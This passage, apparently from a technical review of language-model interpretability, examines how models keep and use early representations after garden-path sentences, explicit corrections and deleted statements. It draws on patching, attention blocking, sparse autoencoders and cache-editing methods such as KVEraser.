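Steering along the direction that separates objects from subjects worked much less well. Moving the states of "the deer" towards "subject" removed more of the residue than random moves did in only three of the seven models, and less than replacing the whole state did in six of the seven. A direction can thus classify a role almost perfectly and still carry only part of the role's influence on later text. If a researcher subtracts a "thief" vector from an early mention and the model still treats Edmund as a thief, the rest of that state may be responsible.

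In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, replacing the states of "the deer" only in the upper half of the layers did not reduce the residue, apparently because the tokens of the next sentence had already used the states from lower layers. A patch confined to late layers can therefore miss an early state's influence, even when a probe works well in those layers.

### Repair, reanalysis and questions about the sentence

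Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report a result that seems to conflict with Ding's. They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders, which break a state into features such as "subject" or "object". When Pythia had read "After the politician signed the bill", it had active features both for the bill as the object of "signed" and for the bill as the subject of a new clause. An early state therefore need not commit to one reading, even if it favours one.

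They then asked what happens once the sentence is no longer ambiguous. Under their definitions, a model performs repair if it keeps using the features it computed for the earlier readings, perhaps selecting some and ignoring others. It performs reanalysis if it stops using those features and works from neutral ones, such as features for particular words, from which it may build a new reading.

Gemma answered yes-or-no questions about complete garden-path sentences. It was right 70.9 percent of the time on sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the first verb turns out to have no object. The features that mattered for these answers barely overlapped with those that had guided its predictions within the sentence. The two sets shared 0.2 percent of their combined features, and none for another type of garden path. Strengthening or removing the earlier subject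 and object features hardly changed the answers. Gemma also did not appear to build new grammatical features. The features that mattered most promoted "Yes" or "No", so Hanna and Mueller concluded that Gemma performed neither repair nor the kind of reanalysis they would expect in people.

Ding's result and this one can both be true because answering a question and continuing a text are different tasks. Ding measured a residue of 0.65 nats in Gemma-2-2B itself. Ding also found that models often answer "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" after the garden-path sentence, but the sentences that produced more of these mistakes did not produce a larger residue. Across ten models, the correlation between mistakes and residue ranged from −0.30 to 0.15, although each measure was reliable on its own.

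The methods also differ in what they can detect. Hanna and Mueller tracked the features with the largest estimated effects, and note that a faithful account of Gemma's predictions would take more than 1,000 features. Ding replaced whole states, which would also detect an influence spread over many weak features. But Ding did not patch Gemma-2-2B, so nobody has compared the two methods on the same model and task.

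### Statements that the text corrects

Unlike garden-path sentences, some texts explicitly correct an earlier statement. Ding wrote 200 items such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Ding then measured how likely "Thursday" was compared with "Monday" after the words "To confirm, the meeting is on". The control text began with "The dinner is on Thursday", which mentions the same day without making a false claim about the meeting.

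In eight of nine models, the old value still shifted the prediction towards itself, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats more than the control. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the prediction moved away from the old value. A shift of 2.3 nats multiplies the odds of the old value by ten, but the new value can still be more likely. If the control favoured the new value by 50 to 1, the shift would reduce those odds to 5 to 1.

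In realistic conversations, old values remain readable and influential. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models on dialogues in which users make requests such as restaurant bookings. In 304 cases where a user changed a detail, probes chose correctly between the old and new values 86.8 to 89.8 percent of the time at the old value's mention and 88.5 to 94.1 percent at the new one's. Just before the model acted, a probe identified which value now applied only 47.7 to 57.6 percent of the time. Some larger models still chose correctly in cases where this probe failed, so its failure does not show that they had lost track of the current value.

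To measure influence, Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of dialogues with the same value at the same position. In one version the value still applied at the end, and in the other the user had replaced it. Blocking attention to the value's mention lowered the model's support for it, relative to its rival, by 14.66 log-probability units when the value still applied and by 6.31 when it did not. Hiding the only mention of a value should reduce support for it in any case, so the informative result is the difference between the two drops. It shows that the old mention has less influence after an update, though it still has some.

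That influence can also outlast the update by several turns. Immediately after a change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. The models had not necessarily gone back to the old value, because later tokens may by then have held copies of the new value, which would make its original mention less important.

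### Direct reading and relay

An early state can affect an answer by two routes. In direct reading, the token that produces the answer attends to the early state itself. In relay, a token in between picks up the information, and the answer token gets it from there. Blocking the answer's attention to the early statement tests only direct reading. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, notes this limit of its own experiment, in which the question's content could still reach the answer through the punctuation and instructions that followed the question.

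To separate the routes through which an old statement can still affect the answer after a correction, Ding blocked attention to that statement, first from the answer and then from the later positions. The table gives the fraction of the old value's influence that remained.

| Model | Answer blocked | Later positions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | −0.06 |
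| Gemma-2-9B | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.48 | −0.20 |

A pull of 1.13 would be unlikely to remain if no later token could attend to the statement, so the second block presumably still lets the answer attend to it. If so, the first three models relay the old value, as do two others that Ding tested, while Qwen2.5-7B reads it directly. Llama-3.1-70B seems to need both routes, although Ding groups it with the models that read directly. In Qwen2.5-32B, the original pull was so small that the fractions are hard to interpret.

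The words of the correction can also relay the old value, because the model can attend to "Thursday" while processing "Correction: The meeting is on Monday". In a model that relays, changing the states at the first statement after the whole text has been processed doesn't remove the information from later states that already contain it. If the researcher patches the early states first and lets the model recompute everything after them, the direct and relayed routes change together.

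Tokens in between can also affect an answer without storing it. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B-Base prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. They used 100 names in five kinds of prompt. When they stopped the other tokens from attending to the name but left the answer's attention unchanged, the model often gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two kinds of prompt, it mostly gave a wrong name or none.

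The opposite block showed that the other tokens had not stored the name. When only the answer lost its attention to the name, nearly all outputs were wrong, although the other tokens could still attend to it. In the two prompts with the most failures, the first block had also reduced the answer's attention to the name, and restoring that attention to its usual strength fixed almost all the answers. The tokens in between had mainly directed the answer's attention to the name, much as the markers do in the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced.

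As a partial exception, the model could sometimes recover Einstein's name from the description's states alone if the prompt described him as "a physicist". A wrong profession or the vague "a human" did not help. These results all come from one model and famous names, so they may not hold for an invented character like Edmund.

Together, the two blocks and the restoration test can distinguish these cases:

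| Effect of blocking the answer | Effect of blocking the tokens in between | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Influence disappears | Influence remains | Direct reading |
| Influence remains | Influence disappears | Relay |
| Influence disappears | Influence disappears, but returns when the answer's attention is restored | Direct reading with guidance from other tokens |

How a researcher blocks attention can change the result. Suppose the answer's attention weights are 0.3 on the old statement, 0.5 on the correction and 0.2 on everything else. Masking the old statement before the model normalises its weights raises the other two to 0.71 and 0.29. Because the correction now has more weight, the model may become less likely to output the old value even if the old statement contributed little. He et al. instead set the unwanted weight to zero after normalisation, which avoids this side effect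 by leaving the others at 0.5 and 0.2, but the weights no longer add up to 1. Blocking a neutral passage of the same length is a useful control with either method.

### Models that recompute earlier states

A bidirectional model can update its state at an early word when the text continues, because it processes the whole text again. In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) fed sentences to the encoder BERT one word at a time, reprocessing the sentence from the beginning after each addition. When "This is the public" became "This is the public service", the state at "public" moved by a cosine distance of about 0.41, compared with 0.34 when a comma came next. The comma serves as a control, because any added word shifts the earlier states.

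They also tested sentences such as "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", where "the grant" first looks like the object of "noticed". For a while, BERT's state at "noticed" was further from its final value than in a version with "that" after the verb, but the difference had almost disappeared one token after "gained". BERT had in effect replaced its early state with one that fit the completed sentence. In GPT-2, the corresponding states cannot change as later tokens arrive, and the middle-layer states still differed between the two versions.

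Rerunning the model takes a lot of computation. For the 29-token watch story, it means computing states for 1 + 2 + … + 29 = 435 tokens instead of 29. Even then, a corrected statement may still have some influence, because its words are part of the input each time.

### Removing a false statement

If a researcher deletes the false statement "The thief was Edmund" from a text and runs a causal model on the rest, no state contains the statement. Appending a correction instead leaves the original states in place, and the model has to give them the right weight. An instruction to forget the statement also leaves them in place.

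Deleting text is harder once a model has processed it and stored its keys and values. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVEraser* that a deleted passage can still influence the output, because the model computed the states of every later token with the passage in context. Removing only the passage's own keys and values can fail completely. The exact solution is to recompute everything after the passage. If a false sentence occupies positions 101 to 120 of a 10,000-token document, the model has to reprocess the 9,880 tokens that follow it.

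KVEraser approximates full recomputation with less compute. A small trained add-on replaces the stored entries of the unwanted passage with new ones that counteract its influence, and leaves all later entries unchanged. In tests on the kinds of task it was trained for, with texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, it nearly matched full recomputation. But it targets the model's later output, so the unchanged states after the passage can still contain information from the passage. A concept vector read at one of those tokens could detect the false statement even when the model answers as if the statement had never been there.

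When a warning comes before the statement, the statement's own states can take it into account, which is not possible with a later correction. Ding tested whether this is enough to remove the statement's pull by replacing the states of "The meeting is on Thursday" with states computed after the label "Mistake:". In the eight models with a pull, 72 to 108 percent of it remained. Replacing the states of the whole context with those from the labelled version left at most 72 percent in seven of the eight. A warning may work largely through the tokens after the statement, and a researcher who edits only the statement's states would miss most of that effect.
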